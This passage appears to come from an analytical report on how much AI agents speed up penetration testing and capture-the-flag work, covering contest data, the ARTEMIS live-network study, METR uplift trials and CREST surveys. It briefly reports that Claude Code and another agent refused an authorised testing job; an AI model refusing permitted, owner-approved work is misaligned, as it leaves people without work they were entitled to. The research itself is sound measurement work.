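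The top group was also small. Hack The Box says it filtered both kinds of team by "overall ranking percentile". If it did this within each group, the top 5% is about six AI teams and 48 human-only teams, and only two or three of the six may have a solve time on a hard challenge. One unusually fast or slow entry could change the ratio of 4.1 considerably. If the company instead ranked all 1,078 active teams together, the top 5% is about 54 teams, and the report does not give the number of those that used AI.

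The top 5% of AI teams (6 of 120) and the top 5% of human-only teams (48 of 958) may not be equally select groups. Entering the AI contest required a working agent, which probably put off many casual players. Only 28% of the active AI teams solved nothing, compared with 54% of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the six AI teams are the top 7% and the 48 human-only teams are the top 11%. The human "elite" may therefore include relatively weaker teams, which would make AI look faster at the top than it was.

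Experts may still gain more speed from agents than other people do, perhaps because they recognise wrong answers sooner. To test this, researchers would have to measure skill independently of AI, for example by ranking players by their results in earlier contests without it. They could then randomly assign agents to some players and compare the gains at each skill level.

### Contest time and working time

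Hack The Box's report does not state when the timing of each solve began. In its later study of another contest, the company counted minutes from the start of the event. If it did the same for NeuroGrid, the solve times include breaks and hours spent on other challenges, as they did in the William & Mary contest.

This gives a large advantage to anyone who can work on several challenges at once. Suppose one person solves ten challenges in a row, each taking two hours. The solves come 2, 4, 6, and so on up to 20 hours after the start, with a median of 11 hours. An agent that also needs two hours per challenge, but works on all ten at once, has a median of two hours. It appears to be 5.5 times as fast, although it is no faster on any single challenge.

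The top AI teams worked in parallel. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour, and even 0ca's cautious first attempt used six machines. A large human team can also divide up the challenges, but a lone player such as diemoeve can't.

Measuring time from the start of a contest can also make agents look slower than they are. One AI team in NeuroGrid started 15 hours late, so even its quickest solve would count as taking more than 15 hours. By the same measure, the four challenges that 0ca's last agent solved would have taken most of the contest, although the agent had been running for only part of the final day. Anthropic reports that when an earlier Hack The Box contest between AI and humans began, the researcher responsible for launching Claude was busy moving.

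Late starts probably affected the lower-ranked AI teams most, because teams that started late had less time to collect points. That would widen the gap between the speed-up for all teams and the speed-up for the top 5%, even if all teams used AI equally well.

Agents also tend to solve a challenge quickly or not at all. At a June 2025 contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, Anthropic's Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Its median solve time was less than an hour, but that figure excludes the 15 challenges it didn't solve.

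*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found that AI agents were about as fast as the top human teams in an earlier Hack The Box contest. The human players attributed their speed to experience, which had already given them the standard techniques for most of the challenges.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim a much larger lead for CAI at NeuroGrid. They conclude that it was 20 times as fast as humans because human teams needed more than 24 hours to match what it did in its first 64 minutes. But their results show that 0ca, the competitor who took more than 24 hours, was also using AI, so the comparison does not measure human speed.

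In another 2025 contest, on the security of industrial equipment, CAI competed directly with human teams. It reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, about ten minutes before the fastest human team. The researchers call CAI 37% faster because it scored 37% more points per hour than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, and without it CAI's lead falls to about 18%.

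These contests used different challenges, and the first took place months before NeuroGrid, with older models. Their results make it risky to assume that any good team with an agent will be four times as fast as a good team without one, though they don't contradict the ratio of 4.1.

### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box published more data in August 2026 in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, which compares the 2024, 2025 and 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams. In the 2026 contest, 54 teams had at least one account registered to an AI agent. They included 17 of the top 25 teams (68%), but only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%).

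Strong teams were therefore much more likely to bring an agent. They may have ranked highly because of it, or they may have had the skill, time and money to set one up. Agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. People submitted the rest, though agents may have found some of those flags for them.

Hack The Box writes in its report that the association "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance". *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a similar statement. However, the report's heading above the same figures is worded more strongly: "AI amplified prepared teams."

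Teams in this contest also solved challenges earlier than they used to:

| Year | Median solve, hours from the start | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 | 15 |

The median fell by 47% in two years. Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator", but says the data cannot isolate a single cause and that better preparation and reusable tools probably also helped. The number of challenges, the mix of subjects and the competing teams also changed. The report is inconsistent here, because the caption for these figures calls the mix of difficulty comparable. A few more easy challenges would have lowered the median even if nobody had become faster.

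The timing of the fall matches the spread of agents poorly. About 80% of the fall came between 2024 and 2025, before agents improved greatly over the following year. In the picoCTF records that Kearns and colleagues studied, the sharp drop came a year later. Their figure covers only the fastest team on each challenge, whereas Hack The Box's median covers every solve, so chatbots may have helped ordinary players before agents helped the fastest ones.

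The count of agent accounts doesn't reliably separate AI-assisted teams from human-only ones, because a team without an agent account may still have used AI. Hack The Box's 2026 rules allowed every team to use AI to summarise code, suggest ideas and write scripts, as long as a person led the work. The rules banned fully or semi-autonomous solving, so teams also had a reason not to disclose how much their agents had done.

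In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player whose team won Australia's largest CTF contest several times argues that scoreboards no longer reliably measure human skill. If so, newer contests will be even less useful than NeuroGrid for comparing experts with novices, because a high rank may reflect a good AI agent and a team listed as human-only may have used AI.

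## When an agent does the work and the person supervises

The solve times in the Hack The Box contests combined the hours agents ran with the hours people spent supervising them. When an agent does most of the work, a better model can shorten one without changing the other.

In the earlier invented example, an agent ran alone for three hours and the tester worked for one, on a target that would take five hours by hand. Suppose a newer model does the agent's part in ten minutes. Wall-clock time falls from four hours to 70 minutes, but active operator time is still one hour. Even with many agents running at once, the tester can finish only one target per hour of attention. That is five times the manual rate, and a faster agent cannot raise it. The ratio that matters to the tester is

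active speed-up = T(without) / (instructing + watching + checking).

Delegation also changes which work people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (the work someone would have done anyway), uplift on new tasks (the work they choose once they have AI) and uplift in value. Suppose a tester has 40 hours and would normally spend four on each of ten important machines. An agent halves the total to 20 hours, and the tester spends the other 20 having it probe 90 minor machines that would each have taken two hours by hand. Uplift is 2.0 on the old tasks and 5.5 on the new tasks, because the whole list would have taken 220 hours without AI instead of 40. If the agent finds nothing serious on the minor machines, the customer gets hardly any more value than before.

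### RAND's re-test with Claude Code

In RAND's trial, people with 2025 chatbots had up to eight hours but almost never finished the harder challenges. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. Model access cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The researchers provided minimal oversight to work around processes that had hung.

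Eight hours was the time limit, and some participants would never have finished the harder challenges, so the eight-to-one ratio between that limit and the agent's one hour does not measure the speed-up. The agent's hour is also wall-clock time, and RAND's summary does not include the operators' working time. In a 50-minute run, an operator who restarted one hung process might have worked for five minutes, or for all 50 if they had to watch for the problem.

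The re-test did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agent either. The operators were researchers who had already run a trial on these challenges. They also replaced older models with newer ones at the same time as they replaced a chatbot with an agent that could run commands itself, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from a more capable model and how much from no longer having a person copy text back and forth.

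One of the timings is also shorter than an attack from scratch would have taken. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after a break-in.

The re-test is much better evidence about whether the challenges can be completed than about how quickly. Challenges that nearly everybody had failed became solvable with a simple prompt. If an expert and a novice type the same prompt and the agent does the rest, they should get similar results in similar times, so the skill gap on that challenge almost disappears. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

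That is probably right for most people, but the researchers did not test novices. A beginner might not recognise a hung process or might stop the agent too early. The student in Schachner and Wachter's study, who had a different agent, still spent ten hours on one puzzle without solving it.

Capture-the-flag challenges also make supervision unusually easy. The flag proves that the attack worked, so a novice can check the result without understanding it. On a company's network, which has no flag, someone has to decide whether each reported weakness is real. Short practice targets are also becoming less useful for comparing operators. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimated that each task would take an expert at least eight hours.

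### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a university computer science department's real network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They gave the same job to several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, which they had built.

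ARTEMIS has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents, and up to eight sub-agents worked at once. A separate triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran one version using only GPT-5 and another using a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Each valid finding earned one to eight points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. The mixed version came second with 95.2 points, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version came seventh. The professional who won, with 111.4 points, had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the machine used in the study.

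The system that came second in Lin and colleagues' study cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. Readers could easily take the $18 system to be the runner-up, because the abstract gives the second-place result and then mentions that some versions cost $18 an hour.

| | Average professional | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only |
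|---|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 7.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Valid findings | 6.9 | 9 | 6 |
| Share valid | 97% | 82% | 55% |
| Cost of ten hours | $600 | $590 | $182 |
| Cost per valid finding | $87 | $66 | $30 |
| Cost per valid finding if a person spends 30 minutes checking each AI submission | $87 | $102 | $85 |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the study's figures. The 30 minutes of checking is a guess, and the last row treats the professionals' findings as already checked because they validated their tools' output by hand. With that much checking, the mixed version costs more per valid finding than the professionals, and the GPT-5 version costs only slightly less. But the $60 hourly rate is based on an average American salary. The study's fee works out to up to $200 an hour, and at that rate both versions of ARTEMIS would be much cheaper than the professionals.

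Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have ranked first by findings per hour, but it came 11th out of 15. It stopped after less than 20 minutes with four valid findings, as many as one of the professionals made in the whole session. That is at least 12 an hour, compared with an average of about 0.7 for the professionals. Most of Codex's findings were the kind that an automated scanner reports.

The study has important limits. Lin and colleagues tested each version of ARTEMIS only once on the full network, and they say their sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Most professional tests last one or two weeks, so people have time to follow leads they would have to drop in a ten-hour session.

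### Checking, watching and missed findings

The two versions of ARTEMIS together submitted 22 findings, seven of them false, compared with two false findings out of 71 from the ten professionals. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password because the server's response indicated success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately.

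Because of such mistakes, the supervisor has to check every submission. If each check takes 30 minutes, 11 submissions take 5.5 hours. A supervisor who only had to do these checks would be a little under twice as fast as a tester who spent ten hours doing the work by hand. The supervisor would spend about 37 minutes per valid finding with the mixed version, which had nine valid submissions, and 55 minutes with the GPT-5 version, which had six. False findings may also take longer to check than real ones. Reproducing a weakness confirms that it is real, but a failed attempt could mean either that the agent was wrong or that the supervisor made a mistake.

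Checking the agent's work is probably harder for a novice than for an expert. Someone who can't tell a real login from a redirect has to trust the agent or ask a colleague, and the colleague's time then counts toward the total too.

Other agents make the same kind of mistake. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes how researchers at California State University, San Bernardino reviewed 111 studies and found that agents often accept plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked. The researchers recommend checking the effects of each action independently, and warn against letting the same model both act and judge its own success. ARTEMIS had a separate triage module, but the seven false findings got past it.

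The review's recommendations would mean more work for the supervisor or the system's designers. It calls for a record of where each password an agent finds came from and which machines it may be tried on, and for the testing system to restore every file, permission and setting it changes. If an agent keeps an incomplete record of its changes, the supervisor may have to search for the missing ones, which could easily take longer than cleaning up after one's own work.

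Checking what an agent submits doesn't reveal what it has missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page, reported some less serious faults with it and moved on. To find the serious fault, a supervisor who read only those reports would have had to examine the machine themselves, doing work they had meant to leave to the agent.

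Lin and colleagues asked the GPT-5 version to look for four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, giving it five levels of hints and up to two hours per attempt. It found each weakness at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. The researchers conclude that it could usually carry out the attack, and that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for. If so, an experienced tester might get more from an agent than a novice would, by noticing what looks suspicious and sending the agent there.

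ARTEMIS also made a finding that every professional missed. Modern browsers would not open a web page on an old server, and the people gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Checking that finding would have been worth the time even if the agent had saved none elsewhere, but a speed-up ratio would not include that benefit.

Watching the agent can take more time than checking its results. Lin and colleagues had a team member observe the agents throughout, ready to stop them, while an IT employee monitored the network. Watching counts as active operator time, so a 16-hour run took at least 16 hours of somebody's attention. Run this way, ARTEMIS would have saved a tester no time. The researchers saw no unsafe behaviour or activity outside the agreed scope, which might persuade a company to watch less closely. But a test on a live hospital or factory system would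 probably still need someone present.

It is also hard to predict how much help an agent will need. Markovic mentions a laboratory evaluation in which a system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative managed three. But on the university's network, Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. The review also cites a benchmark in which agents completed only 31% of attacks from start to finish. An agent can be fairly reliable at each stage and still score that low. If it succeeds at each of seven stages 85% of the time, without help, it will complete only 32% of attacks. A supervisor could rescue many of the others by stepping in at the right moment, but only if they are paying attention.

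### Comparing an older model with a newer one

Nobody in the ARTEMIS study used an agent as a tool, so the study does not measure how much faster agents make people. No trial published in 2026 appears to have timed professional testers both with and without agents.

Researchers running a controlled trial might struggle to recruit the group without AI. METR had this problem with software developers in its second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 people and more than 800 tasks. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

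The results were hard to interpret. Developers who had also been in METR's first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the study lacked the most enthusiastic AI users and the tasks that developers held back. METR proposed alternatives, including shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same fixed task.

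METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. No group worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training.

People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the eight-hour performance of people with the older Opus 4.6. This is a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4).

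This method avoids several problems with earlier studies. Nobody has to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to avoid the study. A script's running time can improve in many small steps, so every participant has a result at every point and the researchers don't have to discard anyone for failing. The clock also counts human work rather than elapsed time, so a person can do something else while the agent runs without making the figures meaningless.

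How well the ratio measures the speedup depends on when the Opus 4.6 group made its progress. Suppose that group had made nearly all its improvements in the first five hours and then got stuck. The group with the newer model would still have matched its eight-hour result at 4.4 hours, so the ratio would still be 1.8. But the Opus 4.6 group would have reached almost the same point after five hours, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. A graph of both groups' progress over the whole session is therefore more informative than the single ratio.

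The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it also doesn't measure how much faster people are than they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as working alone. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them to 0.8 of their normal speed, the figure would be 1.4. The pilot has no data that could distinguish between these cases, and METR's result for an AI research task may not apply to breaking into networks.

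### What a trial with penetration testers would need

A similar trial in security would need a target with many weaknesses, so that scores rise gradually, as they do when people optimise a script. Lin and colleagues' points system could be used for scoring, but their live network would be unsuitable because its owners repaired the weaknesses that participants reported. They plan to build replicas that researchers can run repeatedly, which would let every participant start from the same state.

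Someone who doesn't know which model each participant used should judge the findings, and false findings should earn no points. Participants would then have to check the agent's claims within their eight hours, so the measured time would include the time they spend ruling out false positives.

Recording that time accurately would be difficult. Lin and colleagues counted their professionals as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window, and found that active time did not correlate with success. The method would work even less well for supervisors, who can spend ten minutes reading an agent's log without typing and still be working. Screen recordings would help. The trial would also need a limit on wall-clock time, or participants could leave their agents running all night without using any of their eight hours.

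Refusals could distort the comparison too. In Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code and another agent refused the job outright, although the network's owner had agreed to it. If the newer model refused more often than the older one, a trial would measure its safeguards as well as its ability. Researchers could avoid this by arranging for both models to accept authorised security work.

Such a study would be expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing software engineers on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as cybersecurity. An eight-hour trial would cost a similar amount. If individual testers' times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, researchers would need about 45 professionals for an 80% chance of detecting a ratio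 of 1.8. At $2,000 each, their fees would come to $90,000, not including the cost of building the network and checking the findings.

A trial comparing how much novices and experts gain would cost far more. It would need about 300 participants to detect a difference as large as the one between RAND's ratios of 2.2 and 1.4, assuming the same variation between people. If half were professionals, their fees alone would be $300,000.

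## What working penetration testers report

There has been no trial of professionals, so most of the evidence about paid penetration testing comes from testers and their employers. They report using AI most for writing reports and for reconnaissance, and more cautiously for exploitation. Hardly any give a figure for the time it saves, and the figures they do give are estimates, which can be badly wrong. In 2025, a group of experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

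### CREST's surveys of testing companies

CREST, a not-for-profit organisation that accredits security companies, published two studies of AI in penetration testing in 2026. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) summarises the March study, which covers 62 providers in 19 countries. Of these providers, 69% used AI in penetration testing, and 76% had increased their use over the past year.

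According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network), but only 9% used autonomous agents. No whole number of firms out of 62 rounds to 9%, so CREST must have calculated at least that figure from a smaller group. If the 9% and the 47% are both shares of the 43 or so firms that used AI, only about 20 of the 62 firms used it for reporting.

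The November study was about threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate particular attackers who might target the customer. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CREST surveyed 26 providers and held two roundtables, with a focus on financial services. Of those providers, 21 (81%) used AI beyond experimentation, and 65% expected AI to support at least 40% of their tasks in these tests over the next year.

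The two samples are too different for the gap between 69% and 81% to show growth. Both may also overstate how common AI use is, since firms that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those that don't. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed a larger group of 536 practitioners and found that 61% used AI in red-team work (simulated attacks), up from a minority a year earlier.

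All these figures count users rather than hours, so a firm that occasionally has a chatbot reword a paragraph can count the same as one that has it draft every report.

### Reconnaissance

At a roundtable CREST held in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, senior experts from its member companies said they used AI early in a test for reconnaissance, enumeration and configuration review. These tasks produce a lot of text to read, and a tester can check an AI summary against the original.

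The threat-led testers in the November study used AI most for reporting, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. They listed faster analysis of intelligence about attackers as one of the benefits, but this was their opinion, given in a questionnaire.

Automated scanners were already fast before language models arrived, so any large time saving has to come from the work that follows a scan. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November 2026 account by the testing company TrustedSec, makes this point about agents, which can read a scanner's output, choose a next step and pursue a lead that a person would have dropped for lack of time.

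An AI assistant may not shorten reconnaissance at all, since a tester with two days for it might use the time to follow up 40 leads instead of 10.

TrustedSec also warns that "runtime is not coverage". An agent can run all night without testing whether an ordinary user can open an administrator's page, and it can spend much of that time on a false positive.

Customers have had similar doubts about automated scanning. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. The share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing had dropped by 20 percentage points. More than three-quarters of the security professionals surveyed said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*). Cobalt benefits if customers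 distrust full automation, so its figures should be read with some caution. But a tester who expects a tool to miss serious flaws will have to repeat part of its work by hand, which reduces the time saved.

### Exploitation

Testers are more careful with AI once they start breaking in, when a mistake could damage the customer's systems. Simpson (2026), announcing CREST's March report, writes that providers still rely heavily on people for the riskier stages. In the November study, one commercial provider let AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question did.

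Requiring a person's approval limits how much time an agent can save. If an agent proposes 60 actions in a day and each waits five minutes for approval, the waiting adds five hours. Pogorelec notes that such delays can also affect the result of a simulated attack, which partly tests how well the customer detects and responds to a real intruder, who would not wait for approval.

The most enthusiastic accounts of faster work come from companies that had early access to AI models with strong hacking abilities. In April 2026, Axios reported early users' opinions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber in *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*. The users said the models mainly did familiar things faster and on a larger scale, and had become better at turning a weakness into a working exploit. Executives at Cisco and Zscaler, which both sell security products,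 saw the biggest gains in complex work, such as analysing large codebases and linking several weaknesses into one attack. Cisco's security chief said the models worked best alongside experienced attack teams.

None of these users reported how long the same job took with and without the model. The most precise figure came from Socket, a software security company, which wrote that OpenAI's model had identified a malicious software package in six seconds. That is the model's running time and excludes the time a person needs to confirm the answer and act on it.

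Some of the people quoted also had reasons to be positive, since Socket and another company, Semgrep, had received grants from OpenAI. The chief executive of Illumio, who gave one of the strongest warnings about attackers' speed, had not used Mythos and was relying on conversations with others in the industry, according to a correction by Axios.

A month later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. At the old rate, 75 bugs would have taken 7.5 to 15 months.

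This is not a speed-up ratio, because Axios does not report how many hours people worked in either case. Palo Alto Networks was also searching its own products, whereas a penetration tester gets limited time with someone else's system, often without its source code. In addition, a new tool's first search can find flaws that have been there for years, and a second search of the same code would probably find fewer.

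About 30% of the models' findings at Palo Alto Networks were false, though the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its products. If the 75 bugs are those left after checking, its researchers had to examine about 107 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 54 hours, far less than the months the company would once have needed to find that many bugs. If each finding took a day, checking them all would take one person about five months.

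The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much less impressive result. Mythos found one minor bug in curl's code, along with several false positives and an issue the project considered insignificant, and someone still had to review them all. The time a model saves evidently depends heavily on how many weaknesses are left to find.

Companies that tried these models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers directed the work and checked the findings. Cisco wrote that models produce claims "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, found Mythos extremely good at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. If that is right, the tester's work shifts from finding weaknesses to confirming them, and the time saved depends on how quickly the tester can tell a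 real weakness from one that only looks real.

### Reporting

Reporting was the most common use of AI in the November study. In the March survey, more firms used AI for reporting than for scanning, and most respondents used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to draft and summarise. A tester might paste in rough notes about a weakness and get back a readable description with advice on how to fix it.

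This phase also has the boldest claim about time. Jones writes that some organisations at the Abu Dhabi roundtable had used AI to shorten preparation and reporting, in some cases "from weeks to days". Nobody presented timings, and the phrase could describe a 7.5-fold speed-up (three working weeks to two days) or one of only 1.25-fold (two working weeks to eight days).

The phrase could also describe elapsed time. A report that takes ten working days to reach the customer may contain three days of writing, with the rest spent waiting for a colleague's review. If AI cuts the writing to one day and the firm also speeds up its reviews, the customer could have the report in three working days. That is seven days sooner, but the tester has saved only two days of work.

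No controlled trial appears to have timed penetration testers writing reports with and without AI, and no testing company appears to have published its time records from before and after it adopted AI. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis, 2025) reviewed 58 peer-reviewed studies and found that most concentrated on discovering and exploiting weaknesses. Report writing, the phase in which firms use AI most, therefore seems to be among the least studied.

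The closest measurements come from AISI's pilot with office tasks, in which people with AI explained information 1.7 times as fast but were not significantly faster at drafting a specification. A penetration test report involves both kinds of writing. Its technical details must also be correct, so someone has to check the draft against the evidence.

Several people in CREST's research mentioned this checking as a lasting burden, along with uneven quality and answers that sound more certain than they should. One roundtable participant said, "The AI guard rail is me." If a model gives a weakness the wrong severity rating, the customer may fix the wrong problem first, so a tester can't safely skip the check to save time.

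### Vetted access and the customer's consent

Professionals may be able to avoid some of the refusals that interrupted half of the RAND participants who had AI. AI companies now offer some security professionals models that refuse fewer requests, once they have verified who those professionals are. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, only vetted partners could use it.

Avoiding refusals probably saves little time for a tester who uses a chatbot as an assistant. If the tester loses ten minutes a day to refusals, avoiding all of them would save 100 minutes on a ten-day engagement, or about 2% of the working time. A tester who delegates the work to an agent could save more, because the agent may refuse the entire job, as Claude Code did in Lin and colleagues' study.

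Vetting also takes time, but a firm should not have to repeat it for every customer. Freelancers may find it harder than large companies to get approval. Trials that use ordinary public models may therefore underestimate the benefit to a firm with special access and overestimate how much that access would help a tester whose requests are rarely refused.

Customer consent also comes up in every engagement. In CREST's November study, 92% of respondents thought that testers needed a customer's explicit approval before sending its information to an outside AI service, and 62% thought the same about autonomous testing. A standard contract clause might settle this in minutes, but a bank that wants to know where and for how long the AI company will store the bank's data could easily take up a day of the tester's time.

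### A ten-day engagement

How much these savings shorten a whole engagement depends on how long each phase takes. If a phase takes d days without AI and AI makes it s times as fast, it takes d/s days with AI, so

whole-job speed-up = total days without AI / (sum of d/s over all phases + extra checking).

The table is based on a hypothetical engagement with two days of reconnaissance, four of exploitation, three of reporting and one of coordination with the customer. It shows the effect of writing the report three times as fast, then also halving reconnaissance time, and then adding a day to check the AI's work.

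| | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Reporting | Coordination | Checking | Total days | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Faster reporting | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Faster reporting and reconnaissance | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1.43 |
| The same with a day of checking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.25 |

The day of checking cancels the gain from faster reconnaissance. Without that gain, the engagement would take nine days, a ratio of 1.11. If testers wrote the report 1.7 times as fast, as in AISI's explaining task, and nothing else changed, the engagement would take about 8.8 days, a ratio of 1.14.

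Exploitation and coordination together take five days. Even if AI could do the reconnaissance and write the report instantly, with no need for checking, the engagement would be only twice as fast. To go faster, testers would have to speed up exploitation, the phase in which CREST's members are most cautious about using AI.

The share of work that AI affects is easy to misjudge. In an example from METR (2026), a researcher spends four hours of the day coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 20 hours without AI (16 of coding and four of meetings), so the overall speed-up is 2.5. But if AI makes half of a fixed eight-hour job four times as fast, the job takes five hours, a speed-up of only 1.6. A penetration test is more like the fixed job, because the customer orders one report, however quickly the tester can write it.

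Firms may also choose not to finish early. Jones reports that many providers use the saved time to improve their work instead of lowering their prices, for example by investigating more deeply or covering more of a system. They also have new costs, including developers and systems for reviewing the AI's output. In the invented engagement, the two days left after checking could go to exploitation, which would then get six days instead of four, a 50% increase. The job would still take ten days.

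### How fast work feels and how long it takes

All these calculations depend on knowing how much faster each phase has become, and people are poor judges of that. The best-known evidence is METR's early-2025 trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it chose Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

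| | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers took more time when they used AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even after finishing the work, they believed AI had sped them up, and their estimate differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points.

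The developers also supplied the measured times, by noting how long they had spent on each task. The researchers recorded many of their screens and labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand. So people who could report how long individual tasks took still misjudged the overall effect of AI. To judge how much time AI had saved, they also had to imagine doing the same task without it.

A tester who says that AI has halved the time it takes to write reports has to make the same comparison. The developers overestimated their speed-up ratio by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If a tester who reports a threefold gain in writing were wrong by the same factor, the true gain would be twofold, and the ten-day engagement would take 8.5 days instead of eight, before any checking. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error in a different job, and it could be larger, smaller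 or in the other direction.

The 19% slowdown is out of date because the tools are now far better. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, whereas a penetration tester usually starts with an unfamiliar system. METR concluded in February 2026 that developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier, although its second study could not establish how much more.

One developer in that study admitted leaving out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Newer models have probably increased the gains, as METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 suggests.

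Workers' own estimates have risen too. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Looking back to March 2025, the typical respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues gave a similar estimate that spring. They believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so its respondents may have been right, but the developers' error shows that even a modest estimate can be wrong.

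METR doubted the highest claims in particular. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

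Self-reports can be lower than other estimates, however. When several METR staff members estimated their own time savings from coding agents for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the figures METR had calculated with a language model's help. Replacing a tester's guess with a model's therefore might not make the result more accurate.

A testing company could get much better evidence from its own reports by tossing a coin for each one to decide whether the tester may use AI. It would then record the hours until a reviewer approves the final version, including every correction. If the hours needed typically differ from the average by a factor of two, about 16 reports would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a threefold speed-up, and about 55 would give it the same chance of detecting a 1.7-fold speed-up. A busy firm might collect 55 reports within a few months, without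 building a practice network or hiring anyone to attack it.
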